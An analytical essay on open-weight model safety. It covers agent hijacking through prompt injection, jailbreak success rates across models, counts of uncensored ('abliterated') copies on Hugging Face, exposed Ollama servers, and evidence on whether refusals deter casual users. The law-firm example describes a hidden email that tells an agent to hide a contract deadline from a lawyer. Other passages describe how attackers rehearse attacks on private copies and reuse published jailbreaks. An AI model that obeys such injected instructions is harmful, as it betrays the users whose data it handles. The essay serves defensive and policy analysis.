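A pupil who wants bomb-making instructions from the homework helper can only send it prompts. A criminal who emails instructions to a stranger, hoping the stranger's AI agent will follow them, is also limited to prompts. This attack is called agent hijacking, and an agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search the web or send email.

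Of these two attackers, only the pupil benefits from being able to remove a model's safeguards. The pupil wants an answer that any capable model can supply, so if the homework helper refuses, the pupil can use an uncensored model on a laptop. The criminal wants the stranger's files, money or contacts, which only the stranger's own agent can reach, so stripping the refusals from another copy of the model doesn't help. The stranger could remove the safeguards from the agent's model, but has no reason to, because they protect the stranger's own data.

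The weakest-link objection applies only when the person best able to remove a safeguard wants it gone. It fails for hijacking because that person is the intended victim.

### An agent reads the office mail

Suppose a small law firm runs an agent on its own server, using an open-weight model. A lawyer asks whether any urgent emails have come in. The agent calls a tool that fetches the latest messages, and their full text enters the model's input alongside the lawyer's request. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies, the lawyer sees a list of minor messages and misses the deadline.

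The email trick comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who stress that a good attack leaves no trace in the agent's reply. The agent's log would show what happened, but few people read such logs.

The attack is possible because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares this to older security problems in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The model has to work out from context that the lawyer's words are a request and the marketing email's words are only something to read. Training or a reminder in the system prompt can make it better at this.

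The law firm holds the weights, so it could delete the system prompt or train away the model's resistance, but that would expose only its own mail. It is more likely to weaken the model by accident, for instance by fine-tuning it on old case files. The firm can limit the damage from a hostile prompt by letting the agent read mail but not send, delete or mark it. This restriction works even when the model follows the prompt, and Dziemian and colleagues argue that agents need such restrictions as well as better training.

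Open weights still help a criminal in one way, because anyone who guesses which model a firm uses can test an email on a private copy before sending it.

### How often does hijacking work?

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four US ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, malicious instructions hijacked agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, about 12 times as often as agents running on leading US models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. CAISI ran the downloaded weights instead of DeepSeek's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports, so it tested the models without anything a host might add.

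Less than a year later, CAISI found much better resistance in GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI placed agents in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. For each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places, it used whichever of 31 publicly available attacks worked best against each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. The search covered just one malicious task and one hiding place, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

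Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 open-weight models on two sets of office-style tasks. Reflection, a US company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. In each attacked task, a message hidden in an email or similar material posed as the user and asked the agent to do something for the attacker first. Reflection ran all the tests twice, once with no defence and once with a short policy in the prompt telling the agent to treat whatever its tools return as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against eight of the models.

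| Model | First set, no policy | First set, with policy | Second set, no policy | Second set, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
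| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

Reflection has an interest in the outcome, but its model ranked below several Chinese ones, which makes the ranking more credible. Depending on which model the law firm chooses, this attack could work nearly half the time or almost never. Adding a few sentences of policy also removed most of the remaining risk, with little effect on ordinary tasks. With the policy on and no attack under way, the models' success rates on those tasks changed by between −5.2 and +6.6 points, and a single task in the smaller set is worth 1.7 points.

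These are the success rates of one fixed message, and a real attacker can try others. In its 2025 post, CAISI reported tests on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time, but the best of the new attacks that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now old, but nothing about the newer ones suggests that a model scoring zero against a stock attack would also score zero against attacks written for it.

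Attacks are also more likely to succeed when repeated. On a set of five malicious tasks, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. With an independent 57% chance on every try, 25 tries would almost always have succeeded, but the average reached only 80% because some tasks rarely worked however often CAISI tried them. A defence that blocks the most damaging tasks may therefore be more useful than its average score indicates.

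Dziemian and colleagues ran the largest test with human attackers, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply didn't reveal this. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are closed models, so keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee resistance. The four open-weight models were generally less resistant than the Claude and GPT models. For example, 4.8% of attempts on Kimi K2 succeeded.

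These percentages could overstate or understate the risk to an office. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, unlike a stranger sending an email. But the rates also count every failed experiment, and a criminal would send only the version that worked. When the organisers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus also worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. Practising on a weak open model is therefore poor preparation for attacking a strong closed one, but ideal for attacking another copy of the same open model.

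### Users who want harmful output

CAISI's 2025 evaluation also tested how models respond to users who try to misuse them. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The US models in the evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, so the comparison was not simply between open and closed models.

GLM-5.2 resisted hostile prompts better on some subjects than others. It refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each of which had a clearly malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and that jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks in building software exploits without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused, even over hundreds of steps. It also answered sensitive biology questions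 much more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

If a model refuses an exploit task because of the purpose the user states, the user can avoid the refusal without a jailbreak by leaving the purpose out. A jailbreak score doesn't measure this gap. Developers can't easily close it by training the model to refuse more, because refusing all exploit work would also block security staff who do it legitimately.

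Kimi K3 is also good at ignoring a stranger's instructions but will still do almost anything its own user asks in cyber security. It was one of the hardest models to hijack in Reflection's tests. But when the British and US institutes asked it to develop exploits and attack a simulated company network for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards stopped neither. It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The institutes reported no jailbreak or hijacking rates, and they switched off the filters on the closed US models they used for comparison, so the assessment doesn't show whether those models would have refused.

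CAISI's robustness tests cover only misuse through prompting. CAISI calls the results a "lower bound" because people who run a model themselves can remove its refusals. That limitation hardly matters for the pupils using the homework helper, because they can't remove the model's refusals.

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the closed US models with their providers' filters switched on, as the public gets them, but ran the Chinese models with no added filters. The gap between them is therefore partly due to the filters. This matters for hosted apps, because a host could narrow the gap by running GLM-5.2 behind a good guard model. CAISI notes that tests through hosted services might give different results.

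### One model, two verdicts

Two 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro appear to contradict each other. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful or sensitive prompts, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Overall, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other large models gave fewer unsafe replies to the rewritten prompts than to the plain ones. This may be because they refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks.

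*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that three jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject. The quickest took about 15 minutes and needed only the ability to send a prompt. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and also required control of the system prompt, which an app's users don't have. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

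The difference probably comes from how the two teams chose their attacks. Maple and colleagues averaged the results of 11 techniques picked to represent different types of jailbreak, while Struppek and colleagues looked for whatever would break this particular model. An average is a fair guide to what happens when people try jailbreaks more or less at random. But an attacker needs only one that works, and once someone has published it, anyone can paste it in. FAR.AI's figure is therefore more realistic for a user willing to search for 15 minutes.

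The average also hides a difference between large and small models. In the benchmark, the three smallest models produced about 21 percentage points more unsafe replies under attack than without it. The result is tentative, but it matters because small models are the cheapest to host and the easiest to run at home. The benchmark covers only single prompts, whereas real users can keep pressing over a long conversation. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on eight open-weight models and found weaknesses in all of them.

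### Who can patch a known flaw?

Someone had published the 15-minute jailbreak on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Struppek and colleagues used it unchanged on V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had released without fixing the publicly known flaw.

Suppose someone also publishes a working jailbreak for the model behind the homework helper. The company running the app can add a rule to its input filter the same day, and every pupil will then be using the patched service. The rule will catch the published text and close variants, but the weakness is still in the weights, and a new wording may exploit it. Fixing the model itself requires further training and a new release.

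Someone at the law firm has to install the filter rule or the new release on the firm's server, because the model's developer can't do it for them and may not know the firm exists. Owners have a reason to install a fix for hijacking, since it protects their own data, but someone who keeps a local copy to get harmful answers has no reason to install a fix for a jailbreak and could remove the model's refusals anyway.

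Hosts can filter out known attack text, but they don't always do so. Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own service, where a filter could have blocked the published text, and the text still worked every time.

Because some copies of an open-weight model are patched slowly, developers have reason to put more work into resistance before an open-weight release than before a closed one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extra training would prevent a flaw that attackers would otherwise find. The provider of a closed model could have blocked the flaw for everyone in two days. With an open-weight model, hosts carrying 60% of its use also block it in two days, but the other 40% runs on copies whose owners take 200 days on average to update. The training would therefore prevent an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 200, or about 81, days of exposure on the open-weight model,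 compared with two on the closed one.

This comparison leaves out two things that favour the closed model. Attackers who practise on private copies may soon find another flaw to replace the one the training removed. Some of those 81 days also involve people who keep a local copy to get harmful output, and fixing a jailbreak does little to stop them.

The second point doesn't apply to hijacking, because owners want that protection to work. Extra training is therefore probably more useful on open weights, provided it protects against whole families of attack and not just the published wording. For harmful output, its usefulness depends on how the model is deployed. Extra training is most useful in small apps that have no filter, since nothing else there can stop a jailbreak. It is less useful on a large service with good filters and staff to maintain them, and does very little on a private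 copy whose owner wants to remove the refusals.

### How much protection do prompt-only users get?

Beam is a useful guide to what a developer can now achieve, because Reflection trained it specifically against jailbreaks and hijacking, then had the security company Gray Swan test it with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each goal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that individual attempts rarely succeeded. However, the attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios, and in most of those covering cyber security, general harmful content, political persuasion and hijacking.

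An attacker would find it hard to persist on that scale against a monitored service, because the host can block an account after a few dozen suspicious prompts. Rehearsing on a private copy of the model avoids this. Beam's training therefore gives substantial protection against someone who makes a few attempts, but weak protection against someone who prepares.

Most open-weight models give less protection than that against users who want harmful output. Reflection compared them on conversations written by people, about half of which used some kind of trick. On biological weapons, Muse Glimmer refused or redirected 87% of harmful requests, Beam 83%, gpt-oss-120b 78%, Kimi K3 63% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 24%. Reflection counted even vague answers as failures, so the failure rates somewhat overstate how much real help the models gave. Still, an app built on DeepSeek V4 Flash depends mostly on its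 filters, if it has any, to block such requests.

Protection against hijacking is better, at least when attackers reuse a standard message. The law firm can get most of this protection by choosing a resistant model and adding a paragraph to the system prompt. It should still assume that someone who targets the firm in particular will eventually write an email that hijacks the agent, and it should decide what the agent may do without asking with that in mind.

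## How often are the safeguards removed?

A model's resistance to hostile prompts helps only on copies that still have it. Nobody knows how many do, because most copies run on machines that outsiders can't inspect. Researchers have instead counted the uncensored models that people publish, mostly on Hugging Face. Their totals range from about 6,000 to 12,000, depending on what they searched for and what they counted as uncensored.

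### Three ways of counting

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak". The search found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) as of 9 September 2025, excluding models that don't write text. The total probably includes some models that aren't uncensored, because the search words also included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", and a developer can train a model to play characters without trying to remove its refusals.

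Sokhansanj then sent 50 unsafe prompts, nearly all of them plain requests, to 20 of these modified models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One of the unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. Even models labeled uncensored refused or botched a fifth of the requests. The 20 modified models were mostly the largest or newest in their families, so the other 8,588 may behave differently.

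10a Labs searched more widely, using 55 terms that included Chinese and Japanese ones, and also collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. It found 17,727 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. The AI model GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant, which suggests how much a keyword search alone can over-count. Of the remaining 12,360, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were compressed copies of such models. The rest were blends of several models or datasets for making more uncensored models. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

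In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped which models 17,104 candidates were derived from and what data they were trained on. A model fine-tuned from an uncensored one, on data with the refusals removed, is probably uncensored even if its description doesn't say so. A classifier trained on labelled examples used these links to identify 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. When the team sent 55 harmful prompts to a sample of 84 of these models, they answered 69% of the prompts, compared with 23% for 22 models classed as censored.

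Lin and colleagues also tried simple keyword matching on 2,436 models they had labelled, half of them uncensored. It classified 74% correctly, compared with about 99% for their own method. This test can't show how many untagged uncensored models a keyword search misses, because most of the uncensored examples already carried the tag "Uncensored".

### Why one download total is four times the other

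Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads. Lin and colleagues give only an average of 15,461 per model, which implies a total of about 179 million for 11,598 models. Their data is two months older, so growth in downloads can't explain their higher total.

Most of the gap probably comes from their broader definition, which includes any language model without proper safeguards, even if its developers never added any. The ten most downloaded models on their list account for 85 million downloads, and most of these are original releases that had no safeguards to remove. Mistral-7B-v0.1, which came without moderation, has 20 million. Four others are GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, released before developers routinely trained models to refuse. Many people who downloaded them probably wanted a free general-purpose model to build on and weren't thinking about refusals.

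Without those ten, the total is still 94 million, more than twice Sokhansanj's. Other models that never had refusals are probably further down the list. Hugging Face also gave no download figures for 837 of Sokhansanj's repositories, and the two searches used different search terms. Sokhansanj's total is the better guide to how often people download deliberately altered models, but people who want a model that doesn't refuse can also use one that was never trained to.

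The total of 43.1 million downloads is modest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that many people run at home, had 38.4 million on its own when Sokhansanj collected the data. But those figures are more than a year old, and individual uncensored models have since become much more popular. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 showed 2.77 million downloads for a single uncensored copy, last updated in April, which is over 6% of the 2025 total for all 8,608 repositories.

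### What automation changed

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of how language models work internally. An automated tool then reduced the job to one command. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. More than 40% of the originals in the collection date from the later period.

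The tool doesn't explain all of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, but people still made roughly 155 a month in other ways, well above the earlier 22-month average of 89. Some of that growth probably happened during those 22 months, which an average doesn't show. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models, including copies, rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj noticed a slowdown by August 2025, possibly because companies were releasing fewer notable models to alter.

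Automation also brought in new publishers and led more of them to release more than one model. The number of accounts publishing original uncensored models rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. About 49% of accounts using the tool published one model and stopped, compared with 69–75% of accounts that removed refusals by fine-tuning.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports the same surge, with over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. The story draws on research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. According to NCITE, abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods. In July 2025, Lin and colleagues had found fewer models made by abliteration (548) than by training (1,620).

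Later figures are harder to compare because they come from different searches. In July, more than 6,500 models had at least one of three common tags, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the publication Transformer. In September, a search for the word "abliterated" alone gave 8,159, according to *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026), a French consultant's blog post. 10a Labs had already found more than 12,000 repositories in March with a wider search, so the July and September figures should not be read as steady growth.

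### Who makes the copies?

An original uncensored model is often too big to run on an ordinary computer, so other people compress it by storing each weight less precisely, then upload the smaller version under their own accounts. Compression doesn't seem to bring the refusals back. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% for the models they were made from.

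The originals in the 10a Labs collection have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, and about three-quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found are compressed copies. The large totals therefore count many models several times. In March 2026, Hugging Face probably had closer to 3,500 distinct uncensored models than 12,000, not counting any from before 2024.

Many accounts published original uncensored models, 61% of them only one each, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest of the three made 36% of all the compressed copies, using a partly automated process and taking requests from the public. Another converts models of every kind, and only 6% of its output is uncensored models.

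Downloads are concentrated too. The busiest account in the 10a Labs data also led in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, with 21.5% of all tracked downloads. Five accounts out of 1,303 had 60.6% between them. (The abstract attributes this share to the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts, but the detailed results show that it belongs to just five.)

Deleting the original no longer removes a model once copies exist under several accounts. One of the three busiest accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs says copies of those models persist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other sites.

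### What people build with them

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications it found, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. These are tools for hacking, fraud or writing malware, or for producing content that depends on the safeguards being absent. It called the other 75% ambiguous because they could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The largest group, at 37%, were general chatbots.

Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure, 6%. Two security professionals spent seven days reading through 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of these benign and only 14 malicious. All 14 were for roleplay or stories that the team labelled "not safe for work", including an app that imitates Hitler, and none were hacking tools. The two teams clearly meant different things by "malicious", and people checked only one team's classifications,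 so the 25% figure is weak evidence by itself.

Most of these applications also have few followers. The 1,643 that 10a Labs found have about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each. A few web services are larger. Lin and colleagues describe one erotic roleplay app with more than 14,000 active users, some of whom pay at least $19.99 a month.

Uploaders' descriptions give some idea of what the models are for. About 30% of the models that Lin and colleagues found are advertised for roleplay on erotic, dark or other adult themes, and under 4% for offensive cyber security. Some of the cyber security use is legitimate, and a researcher at NCITE told Michigan Public that police may use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks. An uploader with criminal customers in mind might leave that out of the description.

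New applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the automated tool came out. 10a Labs attributes it to Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, whose library includes ready-to-run uncensored models. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. People who build applications seem to care more about convenience than about the number of models available.

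### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day search, carried out with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 of these exposed servers in 130 countries. They weren't all online at the same time, since 36% were seen only once. About 13% of the servers accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings.

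Around 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. On such a server, a stranger may be able to use that software as well as generate text at the owner's expense. If the owner has connected the model to private files, for example, the stranger could ask it for a summary of them. The model's refusals offer little protection here because the request looks harmless.

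The researchers also found at least 201 servers with a standard system prompt written to switch off the model's safeguards. That is about 0.1% of the total, but the low share doesn't necessarily mean that few people who run models at home want the safeguards gone.

SentinelLABS points out that the 0.1% is a lower bound, because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers revealed. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the servers revealed theirs, the 201 would be 1.1% of the servers the researchers could check. The researchers also looked for standard wording, so the count would probably miss an owner who wrote an original prompt to the same effect.

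A system prompt is only one way to remove refusals. Someone can also alter a model's weights, and the altered model then needs no special prompt. The researchers ranked models by family, so their rankings count an altered copy of Llama as Llama and don't separate it from the original. Prompts also don't always work, and some of the 201 servers may run models that still refuse. The figure is a minimum for how many owners tried to switch the safeguards off, whether or not they succeeded.

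Exposed servers may not be typical of home use either. Someone planning a crime with a model has good reason to keep it off the public internet, while a beginner might expose one by mistake. The scan is better evidence of how many unguarded machines strangers can use than of how their owners feel about refusals.

### What nobody can count

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and its public totals are less precise than its internal figures, which exclude duplicates. A developer whose test system fetches a fresh copy of a model 20 times a day adds 7,300 downloads a year, while someone who downloads it once and uses it to run a Telegram bot with 5,000 users adds one.

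The errors therefore run in both directions, and it isn't clear which is larger. Downloads at least show which models people choose, but not what people do with them afterward. Someone who tries an uncensored model for ten minutes out of curiosity counts the same as someone who uses it every day.

Private removal leaves even less of a trace. A criminal group that removes a model's safeguards for its own use has no reason to upload the result, and neither does a security company that needs an unrestricted model for testing. Because the automated tool made removal easy, a growing share of people may be doing it for themselves without publishing anything, and none of the counts would include them.

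Searches for uncensored models also miss those whose developers weakened refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned of this in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), and Dombrowski and colleagues saw it in one of their tests. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's report, says that people added between 180 and 210 new models based on Qwen every day in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 6,000 a month. Many of these are compressed copies. If a quarter were newly trained and a quarter of those lost most of their refusals, there would be 375 accidentally weakened models a month from one family, more than the 338 that people deliberately uncensored across all families. Both fractions are invented but plausible. Counting only deliberate removals may therefore miss a large share of the models that no longer refuse.

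### What share of models and downloads?

The published counts can still give a rough idea of scale when set against everything else on Hugging Face.

| Uncensored | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 8,608 repositories (September 2025) | More than 2 million public models of all kinds | 0.4% |
| 12,182 repositories, leaving out datasets (March 2026) | 2.43 million public models (January 2026) | 0.5% |
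| About 3,750 Qwen repositories (March 2026) | 151,448 models based on Qwen (mid-2026) | 2.5% |
| 43.1 million downloads (to September 2025) | More than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent language models (November 2023 to March 2026) | 1.4% |

The first two shares are too low to be useful, because the millions of public models include image generators, speech recognisers and many abandoned experiments. According to theCUBE Research, which also gives the January 2026 total, about 85.6% of models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

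The Qwen comparison is fairer because it is between altered language models and other altered language models. The 3,750 is an estimate based on the 10a Labs study, in which Chinese models account for 38% of the uncensored repositories and Qwen for 80% of those. Since people were adding about 200 Qwen models a day, the total in March was probably nearer 120,000, which would raise the share to about 3%. Removing refusals is therefore a fairly uncommon reason to publish an altered Qwen model.

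The total of 3 billion downloads comes from *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the prominent language models released since ChatGPT. Its data cover six more months than Sokhansanj's. If a third of the downloads happened in those extra months, the uncensored share would be about 2%. Lin and colleagues' figures imply 179 million downloads, which would be only 6% of the full 3 billion even though they include all the models that never had refusals.

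In 2025, uncensored copies probably made up a few percent of language-model downloads at most. Their share of use may have been even smaller, because download counts miss most hosted use and mainstream hosts offered hardly any uncensored models. There are now many more uncensored models, and some have become popular, so the share has probably risen, but no comparable total exists for 2026.

Many of the people behind the other 97% or so of downloads may never have asked for anything the model would refuse, so the small share of uncensored downloads doesn't show that they wanted safeguards. Download counts also can't show how often a refusal leads someone to switch to an uncensored copy, because they don't include how many people were refused.

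### How hard is it to find one?

Anyone who knows the right search term can quickly find an uncensored model. Searching Hugging Face for "abliterated" returns thousands of results, and a person may come across an uncensored model without searching for one. In June 2026, the site's general list of models included an uncensored copy with 437,000 downloads among the mainstream releases. Sokhansanj notes that copies uploaded by other people also often lack the login that the original developer requires.

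Many of these models can run on a good home computer. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters. A model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Compressed versions need less memory, and some run on phones. With Ollama, a single command downloads and starts a popular uncensored model.

Hadley reports in *Guardrails Under Test* that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of their release. By November 2026, Stokel-Walker had found altered versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 on Hugging Face, some of them advertised for cyberattacks. The uploader of one GLM-5.3 version claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. A developer releasing a prominent language model should therefore assume that an uncensored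 copy will be available within days, whatever share of users choose it.

The largest models are still a partial exception, because few people who find a copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed own a machine that can run it.

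## What do default refusals change for casual users?

The argument for default refusals is that most people keep the settings they find, so a refusal should stop or redirect many users who would never modify a model or look for a modified one. Uncensored copies probably made up only a few percent of language-model downloads in 2025, but that doesn't show that refusals changed what anyone did.

What counts as a successful refusal depends on the user. If the user is curious or impulsive, like a pupil who asks a homework helper about explosives on a dare, it is enough that he loses interest. People in distress, and many children, aren't trying to misuse anything, so a refusal succeeds if it leaves them safer than a compliant answer would have. Determined users, such as a fraudster who wants help with scam calls, will try something else, and a refusal can at most delay them.

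### What research on defaults can predict

Most evidence on defaults comes from decisions such as organ donation and pension saving. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out choice, where people get an option unless they decline it, with an opt-in choice, where they get it only if they ask. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

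That average is a poor predictor of the effect in any new setting. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and negative in two, and about 98% of the variation between results was due to something other than chance.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also examined why defaults work. People may take the default as a recommendation, treat it as something they already have, or keep it because switching takes effort. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each of these responses. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like something people already had, but the effects did not vary measurably with the effort rating.

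The studies hardly varied how hard it was to switch, so their result for effort is only weak evidence against refusals, even though effort is most of what a refusal imposes on someone who wants an answer. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast the studies with Chile, which once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. Installing an uncensored model is harder than ticking a box but easier than getting a statement notarised, and the studies barely cover that range.

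*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. If this holds for chatbots, refusals should deter a pupil acting on a dare much more than a fraudster who has days to find a way around them.

People in studies of defaults often have no strong preference, whereas someone who meets a refusal has just typed out what they want. The research therefore fits an earlier decision better: which model or app to use. Someone who installs the best-known version of a model gets its refusals without choosing them. Cases where something interrupted a request are a better guide to what that person will do after a refusal.

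### When a warning interrupts a search

Pornhub has run the largest experiment of this kind. In February 2021 it began showing a warning to UK users whose search terms suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot with scripted replies. Both told users that such material is illegal and pointed them to a confidential support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for the Internet Watch Foundation, the child-protection organisation that operated the chatbot.

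In the year to April 2023, about 2.18 million sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of them triggered only one. The warnings seemed to have no effect on the user's searches in only 5,637 sessions, about a quarter of one percent.

The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, and many people might have made only one such search even without the warning. The evaluators couldn't check this because they had no data from before the warning began. They also counted browser sessions rather than people, so someone who saw the warning and tried again in a private window would count as two sessions with one warning each, and therefore as two successes.

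Changes to the chatbot give a better test. The table shows the share of all UK searches that triggered a warning in July of three consecutive years.

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches triggering a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

The share was about a fifth lower with the chatbot than a year earlier, and it was about 9% higher when Pornhub switched the chatbot off. Other things changed between those months, including the wording of the warning, so the chatbot may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also measures only what the chatbot added to the warning. It does suggest that a small interruption deters some people, even those with a strong motive.

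Few users sought help after seeing the chatbot. It appeared about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the support service's website and roughly 68 calls or chats. Users whose first action on the site was a search that triggered the warning generally stayed and watched other videos. Scanlan and colleagues couldn't tell how many also looked for abuse material elsewhere.

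A chatbot refusal resembles this warning in that it appears just after someone has typed a request, when harmless alternatives are close at hand. But the warning also reminded people that they were about to commit a serious crime, and most refusals carry no such threat, which could make them less effective. Idle curiosity is probably easier to deflect than sexual interest, which could make them more effective. I would therefore expect refusals to have an effect in the same direction as the warning's, but not necessarily of the same size.

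### People in distress

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how chatbots treat vulnerable people by default. The study tested 17 chatbots, some of them open-weight, in 2,550 scripted conversations through OpenRouter. It used no system prompt, so the test resembles a small app whose builder has relied on the model's training. In each conversation, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject.

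Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of the conversations it did so in the first reply. A person in crisis who uses one of these open-weight models would therefore probably be referred to a crisis line or something similar, even if the app's builder had never thought about suicide. Such a person is unlikely to have looked for a model that leaves out the referral.

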